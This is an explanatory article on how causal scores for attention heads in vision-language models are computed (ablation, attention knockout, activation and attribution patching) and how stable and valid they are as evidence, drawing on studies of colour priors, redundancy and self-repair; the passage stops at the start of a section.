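# How stable are causal attention-head scores, and can they serve as evidence about multimodal models?

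## What are attention heads, and why would an evaluator want to know which ones cause an answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Its core is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Every transformer contains many small parallel units, called attention heads, that move information from one part of the input to another. Researchers can switch off or overwrite a single head while the model runs and record how much the answer changes, which gives that head a causal score. Evaluators are interested in these scores because they can be evidence of how a VLM reaches its answers, including whether it uses the image at all. How useful that evidence is depends on whether the same heads score highest when someone repeats the measurement under slightly different conditions, and on whether those heads are the ones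 that matter.

### From picture to answer

A transformer works on tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of a word, which the model converts into a vector, a long list of numbers. A separate network called an image encoder divides an image into small patches and produces vectors for them, and the VLM puts these image tokens into the same sequence as the text. Most of the tokens come from the image. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt with about 20 text tokens and hundreds of image tokens.

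The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each token has its own running representation, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer does two computations in turn, each of which reads from the stream and adds its result back. A row of attention heads does the first, and only these heads move information from one token to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) does the second, processing each token separately.

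What a head adds to the stream of token i is

output_i = W_O · Σ_j (A_ij · W_V · x_j)

Here x_j is the residual stream of token j as it enters the layer, and A_ij is the attention weight, the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The weights for each token i add up to 1. W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. W_V determines what the head reads from a source token, and W_O determines how the head writes it into the destination. The attention weights therefore determine where information comes from, while the matrices determine what that information is, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separate. A head can direct nearly all its attention at the image and still move nothing that helps with the question. The outputs of the heads in a layer add together, so a researcher can remove one head's term from the sum without changing the other heads in that layer.

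The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. It uses the residual stream there to compute a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a token with a high logit is likely to come next. Image information can affect this next word only by reaching the last position through heads, either directly or by way of other tokens. The direct route dominates in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kim and colleagues left only the most important heads active and let image information reach just the last token and the tokens that open the model's turn, and the correct answer kept 97.7% of its score. The words of the question received almost no information from the image.

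VLMs have many heads to search through. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied five VLMs with 3 to 10 billion parameters, a usual size for this kind of work. The models have 26 to 42 layers. The smallest has 208 heads, and the others have 576, 672, 784 and 1,024.

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a strawberry and asks, "What color is this strawberry?" The model correctly answers "red", but the answer alone doesn't show whether it used the photograph. Heads may have carried the color from the image tokens to the end of the prompt. Or the model may have relied on prior knowledge, the association between strawberries and red that it learned in training, in which case it would have given the same answer to a blank picture.

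A capability evaluation asks a model many questions of this sort and reports its accuracy, the share of answers that match a key. People who read that figure usually want to know about a broader ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where people care about a system's general ability because it determines whether the system can file their taxes. An audit is narrower and more demanding, because the auditor checks a specific claim about a system and has to be able to defend the verdict to others. Accuracy is weak evidence for such a claim, for example that a medical model bases its answers on the scan.

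Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models could answer picture questions correctly from the question text alone, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts. Newer benchmarks still have it. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It attributes the problem to wording that gives the answer away and to questions that world knowledge can settle, as in the strawberry example. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58 to 64% on three video benchmarks without any video. In the most extreme case, described in *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier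 multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

These results discredit the benchmarks more than the models, because a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. To find out whether it does, an evaluator has to keep the question the same and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replacing each radiograph with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems changed between 48 and 60% of their correct answers. One medical VLM changed none because it answered Yes to every question, which scores 100% on the part of the test where every finding is present.

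Lietzow and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry. When asked about "this strawberry", all five models named the color in the picture at least 86% of the time, so they do use the image for that question. When asked what color a strawberry usually is, with the blue one still in view, they often answered "blue", and accuracy dropped from above 90% to between 18 and 56%. The same model uses both the image and its prior knowledge, and a small change in the question shifts the balance between them.

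Swapping pictures can show that an answer depends on the image, and it requires no access to attention heads. But it does not show how the image affects the answer inside the model, and it covers only the pictures and questions tested. An evaluator who understood that process might be able to predict which other questions the model will answer from the image and which from memory. Head scores are attractive for this reason, but such prediction is a demanding use of them.

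### From attention maps to interventions

Researchers first looked for the route in attention weights, which already assign a number to every pair of tokens. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers lost confidence in them. In 2019 Clark and colleagues examined the attention maps of BERT, an early language model, and found heads that linked verbs to their objects. In the same year Jain and Wallace obtained identical predictions from very different attention patterns, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often had little effect. Michel and colleagues, and separately Voita and colleagues, turned to ablation, removing a head's contribution and measuring how much worse the model performed. Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Meng and colleagues in 2022 developed activation patching, which copies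 internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. Palit and colleagues extended it to VLMs in 2023. Kim and colleagues found that attention is also a doubtful guide in a VLM, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where a head's causal contribution had no significant correlation with the attention it gives to the image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that researchers still usually find "visual" heads by ranking them by attention, and intervene only afterwards as a check, if at all.

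### Three claims of rising strength

An evaluator who has scored every head and holds a list of the highest scorers could use it to support quite different statements.

The most modest claim is that particular heads affected particular answers. Lietzow and colleagues selected between 8 and 24 heads per model, set their output to zero at the last token, and asked again what color the object usually is. In 68 to 96% of cases, the answer switched from the remembered color to the one in the picture. When the question was about the object in the picture, the same ablation changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers. The experiment covers 73 to 212 pictures per model, all cases where the intact model had answered both questions correctly, and within those limits the claim is hard to dispute.

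A claim of location is the stronger claim that these heads carry this capability in this model. For the strawberry, it would be that these heads are where the model brings in what it learned about colors. The claim would apply to other objects and other ways of asking, as well as to the tested pictures. It also implies that the rest of the network does not do the same job, which an experiment on the listed heads alone cannot show.

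The strongest claim is that these heads explain why the model has or lacks a capability. Lietzow and colleagues come close to making it when they conclude that visual answers are the default and that remembered answers need a small set of heads to override the picture. They acknowledge that their main experiment varies the question and keeps the image fixed, so part of the asymmetry may come from how the model processes the two questions rather than from a conflict between the image and what the model remembers. Claims that a capability is missing are even harder to support. If no head on the list matters for reading the picture, the model may not be using the picture, or it may be spreading the work over so many heads that none stands out.

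### Stability and validity

Stability is the degree to which scores, rankings or selected sets stay the same when something that should not matter changes. Claims of effect, location and explanation all need stability, but not equally. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) explains that, for one input and one fixed intervention, a head's effect is a definite quantity that a researcher can compute exactly. A claim of effect about a given set of answers therefore holds even if other pictures would have produced a different list of heads. It would be weakened if an equally reasonable way of switching off the head gave a different result. A claim of location fails if other pictures produce a different list, because it is about the capability rather than those particular pictures, and a claim of explanation then fails too.

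Two of the three main sources of variation are the sample of objects and the wording of the prompt. This ranking came from eighty strawberries, bananas and elephants, and another eighty objects might have produced a different one. The wording can also vary without changing the question, as in "What color is this strawberry?" and "Name the color of the strawberry shown." Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, observed both kinds of variation in text-only models, which used different components for different sentence patterns of the same task.

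The remaining one is the top-k cutoff. Every head has a score, so someone has to decide whether the 5, 20 or 100 highest scorers count as "the heads that matter". In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), the measured effect of removing heads depends on this cutoff. An AI judge rated 68% of a VLM's answers to questions as correct with no heads removed, 72% with the top 5 or 10 vision heads removed, and 68% with the top 20 removed. Removing 5 heads therefore appears to help slightly, while removing 20 appears to have no effect. The paper bases its conclusion that removing these heads degrades the output on captions, whose scores fell steadily from 83% to 66%.

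The choice of intervention is a fourth, less clear-cut source of variation. A researcher can replace a head's output with zero, with its average, or with its value from a run on another picture. Méloux and colleagues found in a text-only model that even the strength of a disturbance changes which components look important, and they argue that changing the strength changes the question being tested. So if two interventions give different scores, the scores may be unstable, or the two experiments may have measured different things.

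A measurement can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities, distinguishes reliability, which means that a measure gives consistent results, from validity, which means that it captures what it is supposed to capture. *Position* (2025) applies both terms to AI, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats both properties as necessary for a benchmark score. Medical questions offer an example of reliability without validity. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) asked a model 60 exam questions that require reading a medical image, each ten times with the image and ten times with a blank in its place. On 38 of them the model was right all ten times in both conditions, so its answers were stable but don't show that it used the image.

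A ranking of heads can also be stable without identifying the heads that cause an answer. Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads of one VLM by how much attention they paid to the relevant part of a picture, and two random halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100. They then blocked the selected heads from attending to the image. Four of their twelve head sets came from attention measured at the last token of the prompt, and blocking any of these four hurt the model no more than blocking random heads from the same layers could. Attention is only a correlation, so a causal score, which comes from an intervention, is better evidence. But a causal score can mislead too. A head whose removal damages every kind of answer would score high on strawberry questions in any sample and under any wording, and its high rank would not be evidence about color.

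## How is a causal score for an attention head computed?

Every causal score for an attention head comes from a subtraction between two runs of the model, one unaltered and one with the head altered. To subtract, the researcher has to express the answer as a single number. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing one. For a picture of a blue strawberry it could be

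D = logit("red") − logit("blue")

so that D is positive when the model favors red and negative when it favors blue. D can move even when the answer stays the same, so it registers effects that accuracy would miss. It also depends on the choice of competitor. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, warn that this choice may mean little where several answers are plausible.

### Ablation

The simplest alteration is to delete what the head adds to the residual stream:

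effect of head h = D(output of h set to zero) − D(unaltered)

Suppose D is +2 in the unaltered run and +0.5 without the head. The effect is −1.5, so the head was adding 1.5 to the lead of "red", although the model still answers "red" without it. Ablation tests whether the head is necessary for the model's answer. It takes one unaltered run per example and one more for each head. For Qwen-VL 7B, one of the models in the strawberry study, that means 785 runs per picture and 166,420 for the 212 pictures the study could use.

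Replacing a head's output with zero is convenient but not neutral, because the head may add roughly the same vector for every input, and later layers may depend on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it slightly more principled to use the head's average output over a dataset. The choice of replacement can change the scores, as a later section shows.

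Both versions are too coarse to show which fact a head handles. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Ablating a head that handles any one of these facts can make the model answer incorrectly. In the strawberry case, a head that only tracks the question's language could get a high score and be mistaken for a head that handles color.

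Ablating heads one at a time can also understate a head's effect if another head compensates for its loss. This is one reason to switch off many heads at once in each run and estimate the effects by regression across runs, as Kim and colleagues do.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout leaves the head in place and stops it from reading certain tokens. A head computes a raw score S_ij for how relevant token j is to token i, adds a mask M_ij, and converts the results into attention weights:

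A_ij = exp(S_ij + M_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik + M_ik)

The mask is normally zero for earlier tokens and minus infinity for later ones, which gives later tokens a weight of exactly zero. A researcher blocks a route by setting M_ij to minus infinity for additional pairs of tokens. In a VLM, i is often the last token of the prompt and j runs over all the image tokens. The score is again the change in D or in accuracy, and a full sweep takes as many runs as ablation does.

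*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in two text-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", the study blocked every head in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, rather than single heads. When the last token could not attend to the name of the company or person, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues stress that knockout reveals where information moves, not where the model stores it.

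Knockout therefore tests whether a particular route is necessary. Even a very important head can show no effect when it loses access to the image, because it may read text tokens that already contain the image information the model needs.

Blocking a head's attention to some tokens also strengthens its attention to the rest, because the weights must add up to 1. A head that gave 60% of its attention to the image and 40% to the text will give all of it to the text after the knockout, so everything it reads from the text becomes two and a half times as strong. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how VLMs compare two pictures, addresses this problem. It selects heads through which tokens of the second picture attend to matching regions of the first. Blocking that attention lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 24.2 in InternVL3.5-8B. In each model, the drop was larger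 than for at least 19 of 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. Blocking the same heads' attention within the second picture had much less effect. The study also tried two gentler operations, spreading the attention evenly over the first picture and shuffling it among that picture's tokens. Both keep the total attention to the first picture unchanged, so they isolate the effect of where in that picture the attention falls.

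### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on another input. The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on the original input and on a comparison input, and store the heads' outputs.
2. Run one of the two inputs again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored value from the other.
3. Measure how far D has moved, then repeat for the next head.

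When the stored value comes from the comparison input, the effect in Kramár and colleagues' formulation is

effect of h = D(original, with h ← h(comparison)) − D(original)

They average this over many pairs of inputs and use its absolute value as the head's importance. Each pair requires two ordinary runs plus one patched run for every head.

The comparison input makes the method more selective than ablation. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) pairs a picture of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass. A head that handles only the grass or the format of the question should produce nearly the same output for both pictures, so swapping its output changes little. Only heads that respond to the difference between the pictures should score high. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues,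 2026) instead adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce the model to guessing, then restores one component at a time. It patches the whole attention part of a layer rather than single heads. The two kinds of comparison input can give different results, as a later section discusses.

Patching a head's activation from the comparison run into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the head is necessary to keep the answer. Patching in the opposite direction, called denoising, tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the answer.

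Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same head. For example, one head might find the animal in the picture, another might read its shape, and a later head might name the animal only if it receives both. Noising either early head would then break the answer, but denoising either one alone would restore nothing, because the other would still carry information about the goat. If either early head were enough by itself, noising one would change nothing and denoising one would restore the answer. Denoising the later head restores "puppy" in both cases, because its stored output already reflects what the early heads computed. Restoring the answer shows sufficiency only in a limited sense. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful patch shows that changing the patched components is enough to shift the output, but changing other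 components might have worked equally well.

### The blue strawberry, worked through

Lietzow and colleagues combined patching and ablation. They started with 467 recolored pictures and two questions about each: "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" The comparison input paired the same picture with the other question. They kept only the pictures for which the unaltered model answered both questions correctly.

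They then took each head's output at the last token in one run and copied it into the other. The run that receives the patch is the target, and the run that supplies it is the source. The restoration score is

R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the target run all the way to the source run. Dividing by the gap between the two runs puts every picture's score on the same scale.

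Here is an example with invented numbers. With the "usually" question, the logits are 12 for red and 10 for blue, so D is +2 and the model says "red". With the "here" question, they are 7 and 13, so D is −6 and the model says "blue". Now copy one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run, and suppose the logits become 10 for red and 12 for blue. D is now −2, and

R = (−2 − 2) / (−6 − 2) = 0.5

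Patching this one head closes half of the gap and switches the answer to "blue". If patching another head moves D only from +2 to +1, that head's score is 0.125 and the answer stays "red". If a patch moves D to +3, away from the source, the score is −0.125.

The flip rate is the share of pictures for which the patch changes the model's top answer. In the ablation experiments, Lietzow and colleagues count a change only when the new answer is the competing color.

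The two measures can give different results. Suppose we reverse the patch in the example, so that the "here" run is the target with D at −6. If a head again closes half the gap, D rises to −2 and R is 0.5 as before, but the answer doesn't flip because the model still outputs "blue". A flip rate depends on both the head and how far ahead the winning answer was before the patch.

Each head has two restoration scores, one per direction, averaged over the pictures. Lietzow and colleagues plotted all of a model's heads by these scores, found the line along which the heads vary most (the first principal component), and selected those more than two standard deviations from the center along that line. Patching the selected heads at the positive end, called "promoting" heads, moves the answer toward the source run, while patching those at the negative end, called "suppressing" heads, moves it away.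 The two groups together make up 2.5 to 4.8% of each model's heads. The promoting set changed little when the researchers repeated the selection on four fifths of the pictures.

For Qwen-VL 7B, with 784 heads, two directions and 212 pictures, this procedure takes 332,416 patched runs.

To test whether the models depend on the heads that patching identified, Lietzow and colleagues zeroed the outputs of all the promoting heads at once, again at the last token.

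| Model | Usable pictures | Promoting heads ablated | Answers flipped, "usually" | Answers flipped, "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

In all three model families, the ablation removes most of the remembered answers and spares the answers about the picture. The promoting heads make up only 1.6 to 3.8% of all heads, since the figure of 2.5 to 4.8% includes the suppressing heads. Ablating the suppressing heads flipped between 0.5 and 19.2% of the "usually" answers, which suggests that the main result is not simply an effect of removing some late heads. The comparison is imperfect because the suppressing groups are smaller, with 2 to 14 heads.

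The evidence for necessity is stronger than the evidence for sufficiency. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the promoting heads are both necessary for remembered answers and sufficient to restore them. As evidence of sufficiency, they cite flip rates of 26.9 to 74.0% from patching single heads' outputs from the "here" run into the "usually" run. But that patch removes the remembered answer, so it is further evidence of necessity. The opposite patch, from the "usually" run into the "here" run, tests sufficiency directly, and it flipped only 0 to 2.6% of answers. A single head therefore rarely, if ever, brings "red" back when the question is about the picture, though the whole group might.

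Small margins could account for part of the asymmetry between the two columns. The models often fail the "usually" question when the picture conflicts with it, so when they do answer correctly, the margin may be small and easy to overturn. The restoration scores correct for the gap between the runs, but the ablation flip rates do not.

All of these interventions act at the last token. Lietzow and colleagues note that the interventions may underestimate heads that act earlier, for instance while the model processes the image tokens. A low score in this study therefore means that a head has little effect at the last token, where the model gives its answer.

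### Attribution patching

With one intervention per head, scoring a model with 7 billion parameters takes a few hundred thousand runs, which is feasible. Scoring every head separately at each of several hundred image tokens, or scoring individual neurons as well, takes many more. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each activation would need its own run.

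Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which states how much D would change for a very small change in each number inside the model. Training software computes all these gradients in a single backward pass through the network. The estimate multiplies the gradient by the change that a real patch would make:

estimated effect of h = (h(comparison) − h(original)) · (gradient of D with respect to h, in the original run)

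This takes two forward runs and one backward pass per pair of inputs, however many heads there are. For the strawberry study's Qwen-VL 7B data, covering both directions would take 848 passes instead of more than 330,000.

The method assumes that a patch's effect is proportional to its size. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this assumption causes it to miss important components.

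- **Saturation.** A head may give 99% of its attention to one token. A tiny change to the vectors that determine its attention then makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. The real patch might move the attention to a different token altogether.
- **Cancellation.** A head may raise D directly by 5 and lower it by 4.5 through its influence on later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.05.

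Their improved version, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly to deal with saturation. It deals with cancellation by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time. They also recommend checking the top candidates with real patches. This exposes heads that the estimate overrates, but not those it underrates, because they never reach the list. They therefore propose patching random groups of the remaining components to bound what the estimate could have missed.

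Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly any from the patched component itself. They compared estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of text-only model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate understated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so a top-20 list based on the estimate would have omitted it.

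The available corrections do not always help. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of the response, which moved that head up to 12th place. But in one of the 14 cases, the simplest version of the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to apply it in several smaller steps. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches some components exactly and uses the errors found there to adjust the other estimates. For the attention heads of two text-only Qwen models, this reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on a fact-completion task. On another task, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models. The corrected averages also did not reliably recover more of the true top ten, which matters more than the average error for a list of important heads.

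There is less evidence on models that take images. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They patched the attention output of whole layers, not of single heads. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate's accuracy evidently varies widely between models, so an evaluator should compare it with exact patches on the model under audit before relying on it.

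### Where a head looks

Ablation, knockout and both kinds of patching measure or estimate what happens to the answer when something inside the model changes. An attention-pattern score only records where a head attends. A typical one adds up the attention that the last token gives to the image:

image attention of h = Σ_j A_ij, with i the last token and j running over the image tokens

One ordinary run per picture gives this number for every head, which takes far less compute than any exact intervention. But the number contains no information about the answer. Kadir and Sonntag point to "visual attention sinks", image tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry nothing relevant to the task. A head that attends strongly to these tokens would rank near the top.

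The strawberry study shows that causal scores and attention scores can identify different heads. In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues selected by patching gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention, on average, when the question was about the picture. In the PaliGemma models, the selected heads gave the image 50 to 90% of their attention whichever question the model was answering, but the content they picked up changed, and patching them still affected the answer. A search for heads that shift their attention between the two questions would have found the right kind of head in three of the models and missed it in the two PaliGemma models.

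Researchers still usually choose heads by their attention-pattern scores. Kadir and Sonntag list five types that researchers have named and selected this way: visual heads, localization heads, CoRe heads, gaze heads and visual retrieval heads. *Seen but Unsaid* also ranks heads by attention before it applies knockout. Its comparison with random heads is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, but not that they matter most, because heads with unremarkable attention were tested only if they happened to fall in a random set. Showing that the chosen heads matter most would require a causal score for every head. Kadir and Sonntag add that the studies of gaze heads and of visual retrieval heads did not test each other's selections, so nobody knows whether the two names refer to the same mechanism.

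## What happens to the scores when several heads can do the same job?

Ablating one head at a time can give an important head a score near zero, because other heads may compensate for its removal. Researchers call this redundancy when another head can supply the same information, and self-repair when later parts of the model respond to the ablation in a way that offsets some of the loss.

### Two heads, one job

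Suppose heads A and B both carry the strawberry's color from the image to the last token, and either one is enough for the model to answer "blue". The answer has a value of 1 if it is "blue" and 0 otherwise. Removing A leaves the value at 1 because B still carries the color, so A's effect is 0. B's effect is 0 for the same reason. Removing both lowers the value to 0, an effect of 1. A researcher who removed only one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters.

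*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and distinguishes it from two others. In an AND gate, the answer needs both heads. In an ADDER gate, each head contributes its own share, whatever the other does. For two heads that carry the whole effect between them, the experiments would give these results:

| Arrangement | Removing A alone | Removing both | Restoring A when both are off |
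|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER, equal shares | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Noising therefore cannot recover a complete OR gate. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss backups. Removing heads in pairs would reveal the OR gate in the table, but the 784 heads of Qwen-VL 7B form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three.

Early pruning experiments suggested that models have more heads than they need. Kadem and Zheng describe work from 2019 in which researchers removed 70 to 90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss. They also describe a translation model that kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads. These results alone are weak evidence that some heads act as backups for others, because the removed heads may have done nothing for the task.

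### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can react to an ablation. It compared two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B, a text-only model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the rest of the model respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because the ablation also deprives later layers of information they might use.

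The difference came from later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused the heads of layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, also pushed it down less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 1 to the answer's logit would then have an ablation score of only 0.3.

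McGrath and colleagues found self-repair when they ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads in several families of text-only models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with large direct effects, the ablation score had no clear relation to the direct effect. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

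Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from other heads. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by the smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Other repair may be a by-product of how layers normally interact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of text models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The reversal grows with the size of the earlier contribution, so removing a contribution also removes some of the correction to it. The five families include Mistral and Gemma, which supply the language models in LLaVA-NeXT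 and PaliGemma.

Backup heads are hard to find until the heads they back up are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three heads that copy the right name into a sentence and eight backups for them. When heads were scored by single ablation, a backup outranked an ordinary head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Scoring each head by how much its effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies Pythia-410M, removing one after another ten heads that retrieve earlier text. As more were removed, the backups' response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so.

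Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair distorts a list of important heads less than it distorts the scores themselves. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay on the list even if repair hides much of their effect, and the errors fall on borderline heads. Kim and colleagues found that no head stands out in VLMs, so this argument is weaker there.

### Scoring heads by removing many at once

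Kim and colleagues studied ten VLMs with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. They asked each model to name the main object in 200 COCO photographs that the model had identified correctly. To ablate a head, they replaced what it could read from the image tokens with averages over 100 other images. The head could still read the text, so this is a gentler form of attention knockout.

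In 80% of cases, removing any single head from LLaVA-1.5-7B changed the logit difference by no more than 5%. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate through self-repair. The 5% figure does not establish this, because the model has about a thousand heads, and most would have small effects even if they all contributed independently. Comparing the sum of the single-head effects with the effect of removing all the heads together would test this. The two are equal if the heads contribute independently (an ADDER gate), but the sum is smaller if any one of the heads is enough (an OR gate).

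Their remedy is to remove many heads at random and work out afterwards which ones made a difference. For each image, they ran the model 10,000 times with a random 75% of the heads ablated. They rescaled the answer's logit to be 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact, and fitted a linear model to four fifths of the runs:

predicted logit = b + Σ_h (θ_h · x_h)

Here x_h is 1 if head h was intact in that run and 0 if it was ablated, and b is a constant. The coefficient θ_h is the head's score, the average amount the head adds to the logit when intact. On the remaining runs, the linear model explained between 77% (InternVL2.5-8B) and 92% (InternVL2.5-1B) of the variance. The method takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 160 hours for the full set.

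The two-head case shows why this helps. Suppose each head has a 75% chance of being ablated in each run. In an OR gate, head A makes a difference only when B is ablated, so A's coefficient is 0.75. B's coefficient is the same, so both heads now score high, although single ablation missed them. If each head had only a 12.5% chance of being ablated, the coefficients would be 0.125. Kim and colleagues observed a similar pattern. Their rankings were better when they ablated more than half of the heads, and above that level the exact share mattered little.

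The same calculation exposes two weaknesses. In an AND gate, A matters only when B is intact, so its coefficient is just 0.25, even though removing A from the full model would destroy the answer. The regression therefore gives higher scores to heads that work alone than to heads that work only in combination. The second weakness is that explained variance between 77 and 92% is compatible with a great deal of redundancy. For the OR gate, the linear model explains 86% of the variance even though the two heads are completely interchangeable. It also predicts a value of 1.56 for the intact model, whose true value is 1.

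### Faithfulness and completeness

Kim and colleagues checked the scores by switching heads on in order of their coefficients, starting from a model with every head ablated. They used two measures:

- **Faithfulness** is the rescaled logit when only the selected heads are intact. A value near 1 means that these heads are enough to produce the answer.
- **Completeness** is the rescaled logit when the selected heads are ablated and all the others are intact. A value near 0 means that the other heads cannot produce the answer without them.

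They then counted how many heads it took to push faithfulness above 0.8 and completeness below 0.2. In all ten models, ranking heads by the regression required fewer heads than ranking them by attention to the image, by single-head ablation or at random.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap widened as models grew. Two heads that form an OR gate would produce such a gap, since either one is enough to produce the answer but both must be removed to eliminate it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that, in general, the smallest faithful set contains any one member of each OR gate, while the smallest complete set contains all of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that VLMs use redundant heads, which make the transfer of image information more robust, and that larger models have more of them.

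The gap is better evidence of redundancy than the 5% figure. If every head contributed independently, removing a set that produced 0.8 of the logit on its own would leave 0.2, and one set of heads would reach both thresholds. But the gap may exaggerate the redundancy, because Kim and colleagues estimated the coefficients with three quarters of the heads off. That is closer to the faithfulness test, which starts with nothing switched on, than to the completeness test, which starts with the full model. A ranking made for the completeness test might need fewer heads to pass it.

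All of this concerns one simple task, naming the main object. Kim and colleagues note that reasoning or locating objects might work differently.

### Answers that no single head can flip

Lietzow and colleagues compared models using the remembered colors that flipped when they ablated all the promoting heads. They asked how many of these colors would also have flipped if they had ablated only one of those heads.

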